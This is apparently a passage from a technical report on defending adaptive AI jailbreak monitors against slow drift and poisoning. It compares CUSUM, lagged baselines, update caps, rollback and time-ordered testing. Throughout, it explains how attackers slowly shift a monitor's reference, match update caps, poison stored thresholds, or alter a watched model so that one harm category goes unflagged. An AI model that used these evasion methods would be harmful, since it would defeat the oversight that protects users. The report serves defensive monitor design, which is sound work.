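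The industrial results may not apply to text. Sensor readings have to agree with one another, whereas a person can write the same request in thousands of ways, so an attacker may find it easier to move in small steps from an ordinary prompt to a harmful one. But attackers can't freely choose a prompt's embedding or score, just as Kloft and Laskov couldn't turn every combination of features into a web request. Without measurements on real prompts, an operator can't know which effect is stronger, or how many radii separate known jailbreaks from normal traffic.

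Most of these studies also gave the attacker more information than a chatbot user would have. Kloft and Laskov assumed the attacker knew the exact current centroid, and the industrial studies assumed the attacker knew the network's parameters. Someone outside a chatbot company may learn only whether the service refused a prompt, which makes careful steering harder. However, the Toronto attacker succeeded against the classifier with only a small part of the training data and no access to the model.

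The centroid formulas give no limit for a classifier that retrains on its own labels, because one prompt can change the scores of many others through shared parameters. Piet and colleagues tested self-labelling without an attacker who tried to steer the updates, so their results don't provide a limit either.

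## Defences against slow change: fixed references, several time scales and limits on updates

A ramp of 0.001σ per observation is hard to detect against a decaying average, because the average moves with it. The operator also needs a reference that recent traffic can't move, or can move only slowly.

### A fixed reference with a cumulative sum

Checking scores one at a time against a fixed reference is a slow way to notice a small shift. After 450 observations of the ramp, the mean has risen by 0.45σ, but only 0.5% of scores are more than 3σ above the original mean, compared with 0.14% at the start. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the small deviations instead. For each new score x,

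new S = max(0, S + (x − μ₀)/σ − k)

where μ₀ is the mean of the fixed reference and k is an allowance, which pulls the sum back to zero when nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

With an allowance of 0.25σ and a limit of 20σ, and ignoring noise, the cumulative sum stays at zero for the first 250 observations, until the mean, rising by 0.001σ per observation, exceeds the allowance. After n more observations the sum is about 0.001σ·n²/2, which reaches 20σ when n is 200, so the alarm comes after about 450 observations in total. Random variation usually triggers the alarm sooner.

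Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, point to an approximation by Siegmund for setting the limit. For independent, normally distributed scores, the average number of observations before a false alarm is about

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

With these settings it is about 316,000, or 13 days at 1,000 prompts an hour.

A common rule sets the allowance at half the shift that the operator most wants to detect. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, a small allowance suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones. The table compares three allowances, with limits chosen to give the same rate of false alarms:

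| Allowance | Limit | Observations until alarm: ramp of 0.001σ | Observations until alarm: sudden rise of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 42.6σ | about 390 | about 48 |
| 0.25σ | 20σ | about 450 | about 27 |
| 0.5σ | 10.8σ | about 650 | about 22 |

An attacker gains little by slowing down. If the ramp is ten times slower, the alarm with the 0.25σ allowance comes after about 3,100 observations, again ignoring noise, but by then the mean has moved only 0.31σ. Against the decaying average, the same attacker could eventually have moved the mean 10σ.

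Honest drift at the same speed sets off the same alarm, because the sum grows exactly as it does during an attack. A small rise that then stops is also a problem:

| Lasting rise in the mean | Average number of observations until an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | about 316,000 |
| 0.1σ | about 12,600 |
| 0.2σ | about 1,040 |
| 0.5σ | about 77 |

After a benign rise of 0.1σ, the operator gets an alarm about every 13 hours instead of every 13 days, until someone approves a new reference.

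Experiments with AI systems have run into this problem. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of agents that carry a learned model of their environment, reports a false positive rate above 95% for CUSUM when there was no drift. The monitored signal was the model's prediction error, which varied over time on its own. Leong's CUSUM results on mixed benign traffic were similarly unstable. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each output depends on earlier ones, because outputs in a conversation aren't independent. The false-alarm formula above ignores this dependence.

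Settings can also fail to carry over between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Within 33 turns, it detected drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. These conversations are much shorter than the traffic in the example, so the results are weak evidence of how a CUSUM would perform over weeks. The same is true of *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which runs a CUSUM over the tokens of a single prompt to find an adversarial suffix.

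A fixed reference also needs protection from tampering. Shire and Kim inserted the highest-scoring harmful prompts into the 1,000 stored benign prompts that set their threshold. Ten were enough to push the threshold above the scores of nearly all attacks, and the monitor then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Because so few prompts determine the threshold, a person can read the 20 or 30 highest-scoring ones before each reset.

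### Two averages at different speeds

An operator who doesn't want a fixed reference can run a fast average and a slow one and track the difference between them. With update fractions of 0.1 and 0.001, the fast average trails the ramp by 0.009σ and the slow one by 0.999σ. They settle 0.99σ apart, which is about four times the fast average's standard deviation of 0.23σ.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at a gap of 0.7σ. Ignoring noise, the ramp reaches that gap after about 1,200 observations. When nothing drifts, about 0.1% of readings exceed 0.7σ by chance, usually several in a row, so false alarms are far more common than with the CUSUM. A fast fraction of 0.01 would cause fewer false alarms, but a sudden change would take longer to show. On the ramp, the gap would settle at 0.90σ, or almost 13 standard deviations of the faster average.

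The gap between the averages depends on how fast the mean drifts, not how far it has moved, so slow drift can escape detection. A ramp ten times slower produces a gap of only 0.099σ, less than half a standard deviation of the fast average, and the ramp can continue indefinitely. Adding a third average with a fraction of 0.0001 would catch that ramp, but the attacker could slow down by another factor of ten, and only a fixed reference prevents this evasion.

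### The gap in EARS C2

Disease surveillance has a similar problem, because an outbreak that grows over several days can raise the baseline used to detect it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which compares each day's count of patients with recent days. Its C1 method uses the previous seven days as a baseline. C2 also uses seven days but leaves out the two immediately before the test day:

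C2 = (today's count − mean of days 3 to 9 before today) / standard deviation of those days

EARS raises an alarm when its test statistic exceeds 3. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) explains that the gap between the baseline and the day being tested keeps the early rise of an outbreak out of the baseline.

Fricker and colleagues simulated outbreaks and set each method to give one false alarm every 100 days on average. In one main scenario, C1 missed a greater share of large outbreaks when they were long than when they were short, because the outbreak days it failed to flag became part of its baseline. The two-day gap in C2 prevented much of this. A CUSUM with a 56-day baseline did better than either. It caught nearly 80% of medium outbreaks lasting 15 days, while C1 and C2 caught roughly 25% to 35%.

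However, that CUSUM can miss slow attacks. It fits a straight line to the past 56 days and adds up the errors in its forecasts. The line follows ordinary seasonal changes well, but it would follow an attacker's steady ramp equally well. Once the whole baseline lies on the ramp, the forecast errors average zero and their sum doesn't build up.

The gap also helps only for a limited time. The average baseline day is four days old in C1 and six days old in C2, so on a steady ramp C2 compares today's count with a mean that is 50% further behind. An attacker can cancel this advantage by slowing the ramp by a third.

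A prompt monitor could use a longer gap between its baseline and its latest scores. Suppose it compares the mean of the latest 100 scores with that of a 1,000-score baseline, and raises an alarm when they differ by 0.47σ, about 4.5 standard deviations of that difference. With no gap, the ramp sets off the alarm after about 700 scores. With a gap of 1,000 scores, the alarm comes after about 520, because the baseline still contains no drifted scores. On a ramp ten times slower, the difference settles at 0.155σ with the gap and 0.055σ without it, so neither version is likely to raise an alarm.

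A longer baseline also gives a steadier limit. With their other improvements in place, Tokars and colleagues raised the detection rate in hospital emergency data from 53.6% to 64.8% by using a 28-day baseline instead of a seven-day one, with alarms on 1% of days in both cases. But they added extra cases to only one day at a time, so this doesn't test how well the method detects slow outbreaks.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover two-speed averages or lagged baselines on monitors of AI systems.

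### Caps on accounts and on updates

The methods so far detect a change. Caps limit how much the change can affect the next update, whether or not anyone detects it.

Capping the number of prompts each account can contribute to an update makes it harder for an attacker to supply a large share of the data. If honest users send 1,000 prompts an hour, an attacker needs to add about 1,260 a day to supply 5% of the traffic. Without a cap, one account could send them all. If only ten prompts per account per day enter the update, the attacker needs about 127 accounts. A cap doesn't protect a reference that the monitor keeps separately for each account.

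*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system for screening requests to AI agents. The system limits how many examples each source can contribute to samples of production traffic, records where examples came from and removes duplicates. It keeps variants from the same attack campaign together, either in the data used to propose a change or in the data used to test it.

A cap on each update limits how far the reference can move, for example to 0.1σ per 1,000 observations. After 3,000 observations of the ramp, the mean has risen by 3σ but the reference by only 0.3σ. About 38% of scores are then more than 3σ above the reference, compared with 0.19% under the uncapped average, which makes the attack obvious.

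But an attacker who knows the cap can slow down to match it. If m₀ is the original reference, c the cap and n the number of updates, then

|mₙ − m₀| ≤ n·c

The right side grows without limit. At 0.1σ per update, the reference can move 10σ in 100 updates. A cap on each update therefore bounds the speed of the movement but not the total distance. To bound the distance, the operator has to measure from a fixed point:

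|mₙ − m₀| ≤ C

With C at 0.5σ, the reference can follow small legitimate changes, but no number of updates can move it more than 0.5σ from m₀ as long as m₀ stays fixed. If the operator automatically resets m₀ to the current reference every month, C limits only how far the reference can move each month, not how far it can move in total. Someone therefore has to check the traffic before moving m₀.

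The same distinction applies to detectors. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which a CUSUM monitors a model that keeps updating itself. The CUSUM takes the difference between each version and the one before, subtracts an allowance equal to the average difference during honest adaptation, and adds the result to a running sum. Steps of ordinary size would therefore add nothing to the sum on average, even if they all went in the same direction and took the model far from where it started.

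Caps also slow useful updates. If honest users move the mean by 3σ, a monitor with either cap will flag many ordinary prompts until a person intervenes. There also appear to be no published tests of per-update caps on AI monitors.

### Rejecting items that make the classifier worse

Another defence tests how a training item affects the classifier before accepting the item. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this in 2008 for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns which words appear in spam. In the attack they studied, the attacker sent emails containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The emails were correctly labelled as spam, but training on them taught the filter to treat those words as signs of spam. When such emails made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified so much legitimate email that most users would have gained nothing from using it.

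Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, handles each new email as follows:

1. It draws a training set of 20 trusted emails and a test set of 50.
2. It trains the filter with and without the new email and compares the errors on the test set.
3. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the email if it causes too many extra errors on average.

In a small test with 105 dictionary attacks and 120 ordinary spam emails, the defence identified every attack and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack email caused an average of at least 6.8 legitimate emails to lose their correct label, compared with at most 4.4 for each ordinary spam email.

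The defence failed against attacks on one future email, such as a competitor's bid. Those attack emails contained words from the bid, so they had little effect on how the classifier handled the messages in the test set. Slow poisoning has the same advantage, because each item changes the classifier too little to stand out. Testing a whole week's data together could reveal the items' combined effect, provided the test set includes the kind of attack that the poisoning is meant to help.

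Retraining a language-model classifier ten times for every prompt would also take a lot of computation. Recent systems test a whole update instead. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which looks for prompts that pull an agent away from its intended role, adjusts its reference texts after users mark alarms as correct or false. It runs the same evaluation on the original and adjusted texts before the adjusted ones go into use. Its thresholds come from 100 synthetic prompts, half of them deviations. With a test of that size, one extra miss lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, so small losses would be hard to see.

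Small losses can add up when each update is compared only with the previous version. If each update may lose one percentage point, 20 updates may lose 20 points. Requiring every update to stay within one point of the original on the same test limits the total loss on that test to one point.

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to agents rather than monitors. Its method records examples of the released model's safe behaviour, predicts how each fine-tuning step would affect them, and penalises only the steps that would weaken that behaviour. A monitor's operator could do the same with stored attacks, although this would also preserve any mistakes in the original monitor's recorded behaviour.

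### Can a monitor distinguish honest from hostile drift?

Any method that uses only the scores, such as the decaying average, has no information about who caused a change. If honest users at one service and an attacker at another produce the same sequence of scores, the method will make the same updates and raise the same alarms at both. It therefore can't follow the gradual change from honest users while resisting the same change from an attacker.

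*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this trade-off on simulated groups of AI agents. Five agents based on GPT-4o-mini answered one another's questions and stored what they learned. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time. The monitor summarised the group's behaviour as one number per round and raised an alarm when that number left a normal range.

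When the range came from rounds 100 to 300 and stayed fixed, honest learning caused repeated alarms. When it came from the latest 200 rounds, those alarms mostly disappeared. Helm and colleagues then made one agent replace its answers with a fixed phrase increasingly often from round 400, up to 75% of the time. When this change took 10 rounds, the moving range detected it clearly. When it took 800, the group's behaviour stayed largely within the range, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level than after the faster change.

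Slower attacks again caused fewer alarms in 100 further simulations of each case, which used a simple function in place of the language model. Helm and colleagues also prove that, for any moving range of this type, a slow enough attack can shift the group undetected, up to a ceiling that depends on the system. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Their experiments compared only a fixed range and a moving one, and did not test a CUSUM, two-speed averages or caps. The monitor also computed its summary from all rounds at once, including later ones, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have in deployment.

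The accuracy measurements suggest an answer to the conjecture. An operator can keep the correct answers to the 40 questions whose answers never change and test the agents against them directly. Honest learning shouldn't make the agents less accurate on these questions. The test uses information that isn't in the unlabelled behaviour, so the argument about identical sequences doesn't apply to it.

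Stored attacks do the same for a prompt monitor. Suppose their scores average 5σ above the original benign mean, with a standard deviation of σ, and the monitor's threshold is always 3σ above its reference. As the reference rises, the monitor catches fewer of them:

| Rise in the reference | Stored attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% |
| 1σ | 84% |
| 2σ | 50% |

With 200 stored attacks, the number missed would rise from about 5 to about 32 by the time the reference had moved 1σ. The operator would learn that the monitor had got worse without having to decide who caused it.

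The labelled examples have to cover the attacks that matter. In another experiment by Shire and Kim, an attacker controlled an update to the watched model and tried to hide one category of harm from the monitor. For one of the three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five runs. Neither a check on how well the monitor ranked stored prompts nor an estimate of its false positive rate detected the attack. A check on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories flagged every successful case. Shire and Kim added that check after seeing the attack work, so it still needs a test against attackers who know about it.

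Labels must also come from someone the attacker doesn't control. The user feedback in *Nautilus Compass* would be risky in a monitor that watches those same users for abuse. *LiSA* (2026) limits the damage from bad reports by keeping its basic classifier fixed and storing user corrections in a separate memory, whose broad rules take effect only with enough support. An attacker could still submit many consistent reports to gain that support. An independent test of what a prompt does, such as Active Monitoring by Piet and colleagues, needs no user reports.

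Provenance, the record of where data came from, is a second kind of evidence. An operator can recalculate the reference without new accounts, or without the accounts that contributed most to its movement. If the movement disappears, a small group caused it, and the operator can investigate that group. If it remains across long-standing customers, honest drift is more likely. This check could miss an attacker with many old accounts, and it could wrongly flag a new customer whose work is unusual but harmless.

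Poisoned items can sometimes be detected without labels. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues added noise to the inputs of detectors that attackers had already poisoned with a hidden pattern. In one test on network traffic, the noise changed the detector's output by about 225% for inputs with the pattern, 150% for unpoisoned traffic from an application new to the detector, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The output changed most for inputs with the pattern because the noise damaged the pattern that had disguised them. A gradual shift made up of ordinary prompts has no such pattern, so this method wouldn't help detect it.

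### When and how to roll back

If a check fails, the operator can return to an earlier version of the monitor. This requires saving each version's classifier, threshold and reference together, because a threshold set for one version of the classifier can flag the wrong share of prompts when used with another. For a probe, the operator also has to record which version of the watched model it was trained on.

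A slow attack makes it hard to know how far back to go. One standard method estimates that the change began when the CUSUM was last at zero. On the ramp without noise, this estimate would be around observation 250, when the mean had already risen by 0.25σ. The operator should therefore choose a version from well before the estimated start and test it on stored attacks.

Rolling back everything would also discard what the classifier had learned about new attacks. A better procedure keeps the verified attack examples, removes data from suspicious sources, and then repeats the later updates from the earlier version. The operator can do this only if it has stored the data by source and date, and storing user data may conflict with privacy rules.

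The operator should decide in advance which results trigger a rollback and who can approve a new version. *Persona Guardrail* describes approval rules that the operator could follow. Alarms and errors can start an investigation but never change the active policy, and whoever proposes a change can't alter the labels or approve the proposal.

The table compares the defences on the ramp of 0.001σ per observation, using the settings above and ignoring noise in the detection times:

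| Defence | Effect on the ramp | Main cost | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference with CUSUM | Alarm after about 450 observations | Honest drift also raises alarms | Very small shifts, and attacks that don't change the mean |
| Two averages | Alarm after about 1,200 observations | Frequent false alarms with a fast average this noisy | A ramp ten times slower |
| Lagged baseline | Alarm after about 520 observations | The operator has to store about 2,100 scores | A ramp ten times slower |
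| Cap per account | No alarm, but one account has little influence | Heavy users count for less | Attackers with many accounts, and any attack on a per-account reference |
| Cap per update | The reference moves 1σ while the mean moves 10σ | More false alarms during fast honest drift | A ramp that stays below the cap |
| Cap from a fixed point | The reference never moves more than 0.5σ | A person has to approve larger honest changes | Attacks that need a shift of 0.5σ or less |
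| Rejection on negative impact | Little effect if it tests items one at a time | Repeated training and a clean test set | Items that each do little harm, and attacks missing from the test set |

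## Testing an update rule before and during deployment

The figures for these defences assume smooth ramps and independent scores. An operator who combines several of them, or retrains the classifier as well, can't predict the result by calculation and has to run the whole procedure on test data.

The test has to cover the update rule as well as the current classifier, because next week the rule will produce another classifier from data that nobody has seen yet. The rule includes which prompts enter an update, who labels them, how quickly their weight decays, how the threshold moves and what can block a release. The test feeds the rule a stream of prompts in order and runs every update along the way.

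All the prompts in a stream share one history, so even a long stream is only one trial of the rule. If a rule gets through 59 independently generated streams without failing, the operator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of such streams.

### Predicting before learning

The standard procedure is prequential evaluation, or test-then-train, which uses each item first as a test and then as training data. For a monitor, it works as follows:

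1. A prompt arrives, and the current version of the monitor scores it.
2. The test software stores the score and the decision.
3. When the label arrives, the software compares it with the stored decision and updates the error rates.
4. The update rule may now learn from the prompt and its label.

A prompt's label may arrive weeks after the monitor's decision. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) keeps each prompt in a queue until its label arrives, then scores the prediction the monitor made when the prompt came in. Using the latest version's prediction instead would overstate the monitor's performance, because that version may have learned from near-copies of the prompt whose labels arrived in the meantime.

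*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes an extension that also records the later predictions made for an item until its label arrives. For a monitor that blocks prompts, the first prediction matters most because the chatbot has already answered by the time the later ones are made. The later predictions show how soon the operator could have found a missed attack in stored traffic.

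An average over the whole stream reacts slowly to a new failure. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the first 900 attacks and 50% of the next 100. Its overall miss rate is only 9.5%. The survey recommends using a sliding window or exponential decay to forget old predictions, and computing the miss rate this way would show the failure much sooner.

Prequential evaluation also works when only some items have labels, but *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* warns that scoring only those items introduces selection bias. The test therefore needs labels from a random audit as well as from reviewed alarms.

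When labels arrive in batches, an operator can test and train on a week of prompts at a time. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, calls this approach interleaved chunks and notes that it allows ordinary measures such as ROC-AUC. *JailbreaksOverTime* used weekly chunks.

### How a random split leaks the future

Many studies shuffle all the data and hold out a random part for testing. Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part once, using a classifier trained on the other nine. If a jailbreak has 40 examples, about 36 are in the training data each time. The test then measures how well the classifier recognises a jailbreak it was trained on, although in deployment it would have had no training examples of that jailbreak when the first one appeared.

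Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates results for malware classifiers. Their framework, which shares its name with the app collection in Ghiani and colleagues' experiments, sets three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training item is older than every test item.
- Within each test period, malware and harmless apps come from the same dates.
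- The share of malware in the test data matches its share in the real world.

They applied these conditions to 129,728 Android apps, a tenth of them malware, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. The F1 score of Drebin, a linear classifier, fell from 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation to 0.58 in this time-ordered test. The score of MaMaDroid, which models the order of calls inside an app, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

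The ranking of the classifiers changed too. MaMaDroid had the best published result, an F1 score of up to 0.99, but came last in the realistic test. Its published result came from a random split of data in which 86% of the apps were malware.

An unrealistic share of attacks in the test set would distort results for a prompt monitor even more. If half the test prompts were attacks, 99.9% of the alarms from the monitor in the running example would be correct, and its F1 score would be 0.89. On real traffic, 7% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.14.

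Taking the malware and the harmless apps from different years has a less predictable effect. A classifier can then learn to tell the years apart. In the first study, this mismatch in dates raised Drebin's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.77. In a later, larger study by some of the same researchers, the mismatch lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.30. A prompt monitor would face the same problem if its test set combined jailbreaks from 2023 with benign prompts from 2026.

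### One score for a long test

To compare classifiers over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time, or AUT. If f₁ to f_N are a classifier's scores in N successive months,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ ½·(fₖ + fₖ₊₁), summed over k from 1 to N − 1

This is the average height of the performance curve, and a classifier with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tracked two classifiers over four years on 259,230 apps. Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 in cross-validation but an AUT of only 0.50. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, scored 0.84 and 0.49 on the same two measures. In the first study, a neural network had looked more robust than the other classifiers. It still led over the first two years of the longer test, but the lead had disappeared by the end of the fourth year.

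A single AUT figure may not show when a classifier fails. A score that falls steadily from 1 to 0 has the same AUT as one that stays at 0.5. Drebin's AUT over three-month periods was 0.75 at the start of the four years and 0.14 at the end. An operator deciding whether to keep a monitor running also needs the monthly figures, especially the worst one.

Some malware drifts more slowly. Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for Windows programs and 0.97 over ten weeks for PDF files. The share of attacks differed between these datasets, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an operator can't copy a retraining schedule from another field.

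Both studies treat success on old malware as potentially misleading, because a classifier that has seen one variant will probably recognise others. That is sensible for measuring performance on new threats. But a prompt monitor also has to catch old jailbreaks that return, so its operator should test it on those too and report the result separately.

### Baselines for comparison

A rule's results mean little without simpler alternatives run on the same stream. Every test should include at least these:

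- *No update.* The first version stays in place. A rule that does worse than this is harmful, as self-labelling was in Minnei and colleagues' malware tests.
- *Cumulative retraining.* The classifier trains on everything so far, with the labels the operator would really have had. A rule that forgets old data should do better than this on at least some streams, or the forgetting has no benefit.
- *Retraining with true labels.* The classifier trains on everything with a correct label for every item. Few rules will beat this, but it shows how much improvement better labels could bring.

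Pendlebury and colleagues' results for Drebin show how to use such comparisons. Each month, the classifier retrained after people had labelled some share of the new apps, chosen because the classifier was least certain about them:

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None (no update) | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 |
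| All | 71,988 | 0.818 |

With 709 labels, the classifier got 54% of the improvement it got from labelling everything. At 80 labels a day, labelling would take nine days instead of 900. The full-label result also assumes that labels arrive sooner than they would in deployment, because antivirus verdicts can take about a year to settle and the study used settled verdicts even for apps only a month old.

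Another useful baseline retrains on a fixed schedule without looking for drift. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared methods that respond to detected drift with ordinary methods on 11 data streams. The ordinary methods, which included a random forest retrained on all past data after every 50 items, often did better.

### Seven test streams

An operator can record real traffic and then add changes at known times. A basic suite for a monitor would contain the following:

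| Test | What happens in the stream | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | Ordinary traffic with its usual daily pattern | False alarms per month |
| Sudden change | A new jailbreak replaces most known attacks overnight | Detection delay and recovery time |
| Slow ramp | Benign scores rise at several different speeds | Total movement from a fixed reference before an alarm |
| Returning attack | A family of attacks is active for a week, disappears for a year and returns | Misses in the worst attack family, and regressions |
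| Flood | One source sends a week's worth of prompts in an hour | Total movement of the reference, and recovery time |
| Delayed labels | The streams above, with labels that arrive after a day, after a month or never | Increase in recovery time and misses |
| Informed attacker | Someone who knows the rule tries to defeat it with a limited number of accounts and prompts | Highest miss rate and largest movement the attacker achieves |

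Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the first alarm. Recovery time is measured from the same start until the miss rate returns to normal and stays there, for example within two percentage points of the miss rate of a version retrained with true labels. Recovery can take much longer than detection. A detector may raise an alarm within an hour, but the monitor keeps missing the new jailbreak until reviewers have labelled enough examples and the operator has released an update.

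Misses should be counted separately for each attack family. If a monitor stops detecting one of 50 equally common families, its overall miss rate rises by at most two percentage points, even though it now misses every attack in that family.

Slow ramps need to be tested at several speeds because an attacker will choose the speed that works best. The two averages in the earlier example detected a ramp of 0.001σ per observation but not one ten times slower. Leong's main test replaced all the traffic at once, so it corresponds to the sudden change in this suite.

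The test against an informed attacker is the hardest to set up. A fixed script covers only the strategies its author thought of, so a rule can pass because the script was poor. A better test is to give someone the code, settings and update schedule, and let them search for the most damaging sequence of prompts within a limit, such as 5% of the traffic. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on a classifier as an artificially induced worst case of drift. Even a careful search may miss that worst case, so a pass means only that this tester failed within this limit.

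The operator should set the pass marks before running the tests. Many update rules have a setting, such as a half-life, and changing it improves one result but worsens another, so someone who has already seen the results can easily choose pass marks that their preferred rule meets.

### A rule that passes on accuracy and fails the slow ramp

In this test, the earlier ramp of 0.001σ per prompt runs for 3,000 prompts against a monitor that raises an alarm at 3σ above its reference. All of these prompts are harmless, so any alarm on them is false. The operator also has the stored attacks from the earlier example, which average 5σ above the original benign mean. The monitor initially catches 97.7% of these attacks.

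The table compares three update rules. The first uses a decaying average with an update fraction of 0.01. The second uses the same average but keeps it within 0.5σ of its starting point. The third never changes the reference.

| Reference | Accuracy on the stream | False alarms | Final movement of the reference | Stored attacks caught at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying average | 99.8% | about 6 | 2.9σ | 18% |
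| Decaying average with a cap | 93% | about 200 | 0.5σ | 93% |
| Fixed | 87% | about 400 | 0 | 97.7% |

The decaying average is clearly the most accurate rule, but by the end of the test it misses more than four in five of the stored attacks. Adding attacks to the stream at their natural rate wouldn't change the ranking, because at one attack per 10,000 prompts, 3,000 prompts would probably contain none.

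The slow-ramp test finds the problem because it measures movement. If the operator allows at most 0.5σ of movement without an alarm, the decaying average fails after about 600 prompts, when it has produced about one false alarm, a normal number. The stored attacks are a second check.

A classifier's error rate can fall while the data is still drifting. In an experiment in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018), the correct boundary between two classes rotated at a constant speed, and the classifier's errors decreased during the drift as its estimate caught up with the moving boundary.

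### Weaknesses of drift-detector benchmarks

Published rankings of drift detectors often measure something other than how well they detect drift, so they can mislead an operator choosing one. The Electricity dataset, used in dozens of drift experiments, records every half hour whether the price in an Australian electricity market was up or down. Consecutive labels usually agree, so Gower-Winter and colleagues got 84.8% accuracy by always repeating the last label. A simple classifier reached only 82.4% when combined with DDM and 82.3% with ADWIN, two popular drift detectors.

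Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, warned that high accuracy on the Electricity dataset doesn't show that a method adapts well. Wares, Isaacs and Elyan (2019), in *Data stream mining*, describe an experiment by Bifet in which a "detector" that ignored the data and raised an alarm every 60 items gave higher accuracy than the leading detectors on Electricity and on a dataset about forests. Frequent retraining helped whether or not the data had changed. Prompt traffic could produce the same misleading result if an attack campaign sends many near-copies in a row.

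Researchers can avoid this by scoring the alarms directly, which requires knowing when drift occurred. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) took seven real datasets, shuffled them to remove existing drift, and then introduced a change at a random point. The study ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change, and chose each detector's settings on the other six datasets.

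No detector was best for every type of change. One that used only input features ranked first of 14 when the features were suddenly reordered, but its average rank was 13.1 when labels were swapped and the inputs stayed the same. Most detectors also did worse when a change was gradual.

The design has gaps that matter for monitors. Shuffling removes daily patterns and bursts, which are a major source of false alarms in real traffic. Each trial contains only one change, so earlier conditions never return. The framework assumes that labels arrive immediately, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't cover incremental drift, which includes a slow ramp.

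The ranking can also depend on the classifier whose errors the detector watches. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested three detectors on one artificial stream with gradual drift. Their score divides the average time between false alarms by the average detection delay, then multiplies the result by the share of drifts detected:

| Detector | Score with naive Bayes | Score with a Hoeffding tree |
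|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| CUSUM | 14.2 | 40.4 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 |

The drift detector DDM went from best to worst when the classifier changed from naive Bayes, a simple probability model, to a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from a stream of data. DDM's average time between false alarms fell from about 238,000 items to 1,400. An operator therefore has to test a detector with the classifier it will monitor.

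Benchmarks also define the false alarm rate differently. Cerqueira and colleagues use the number of false alarms in a given period, while Iovine and colleagues use the share of alarms that are false, excluding repeated alarms for the same drift. A detector with one correct alarm and one false alarm in a year has a rate of 50% by the second definition, although its operator would hardly notice the false alarm. Both benchmarks count an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set time, so one that comes just too late counts as a false alarm and the drift counts as missed.

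Most of these detectors track a classifier's errors. The error rate on traffic hardly rises on the slow ramp with a decaying average, so even an excellent error-based detector would have almost nothing to detect.

### How many attacks and benign prompts a test needs

The formula for the size of a random audit, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), also gives the number of attacks that a monitor must catch without a single miss to support a miss rate below p with 95% confidence. For a miss rate below 1%, it gives 299 attacks, and for a false positive rate below 0.1%, it gives 2,995 benign prompts. If the monitor makes any errors, the test has to be larger:

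| Errors in the test | Attacks needed for a miss rate below 1% | Benign prompts needed for a false positive rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The operator has to choose the size in advance. Adding attacks after each miss until the result looks good enough would invalidate the 95%.

A good monitor can easily fail such a test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 attacks. Similarly, a monitor whose threshold gives a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% will flag about three of 2,995 benign prompts on average. To pass reliably, a monitor must have an error rate well below the limit, or the test must be much larger and allow some errors.

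Many monitors aren't close to a 1% miss rate. The one in the running example would miss about 60 of 299 attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 20% ± 4.5 percentage points. Narrowing that to ± 2 points takes about 1,540 attacks. A set of 299 attacks is still useful for detecting regressions. If the old version caught all 299 and the new one does too, the operator can conclude that the new version misses fewer than 1% of the attacks the old one caught.

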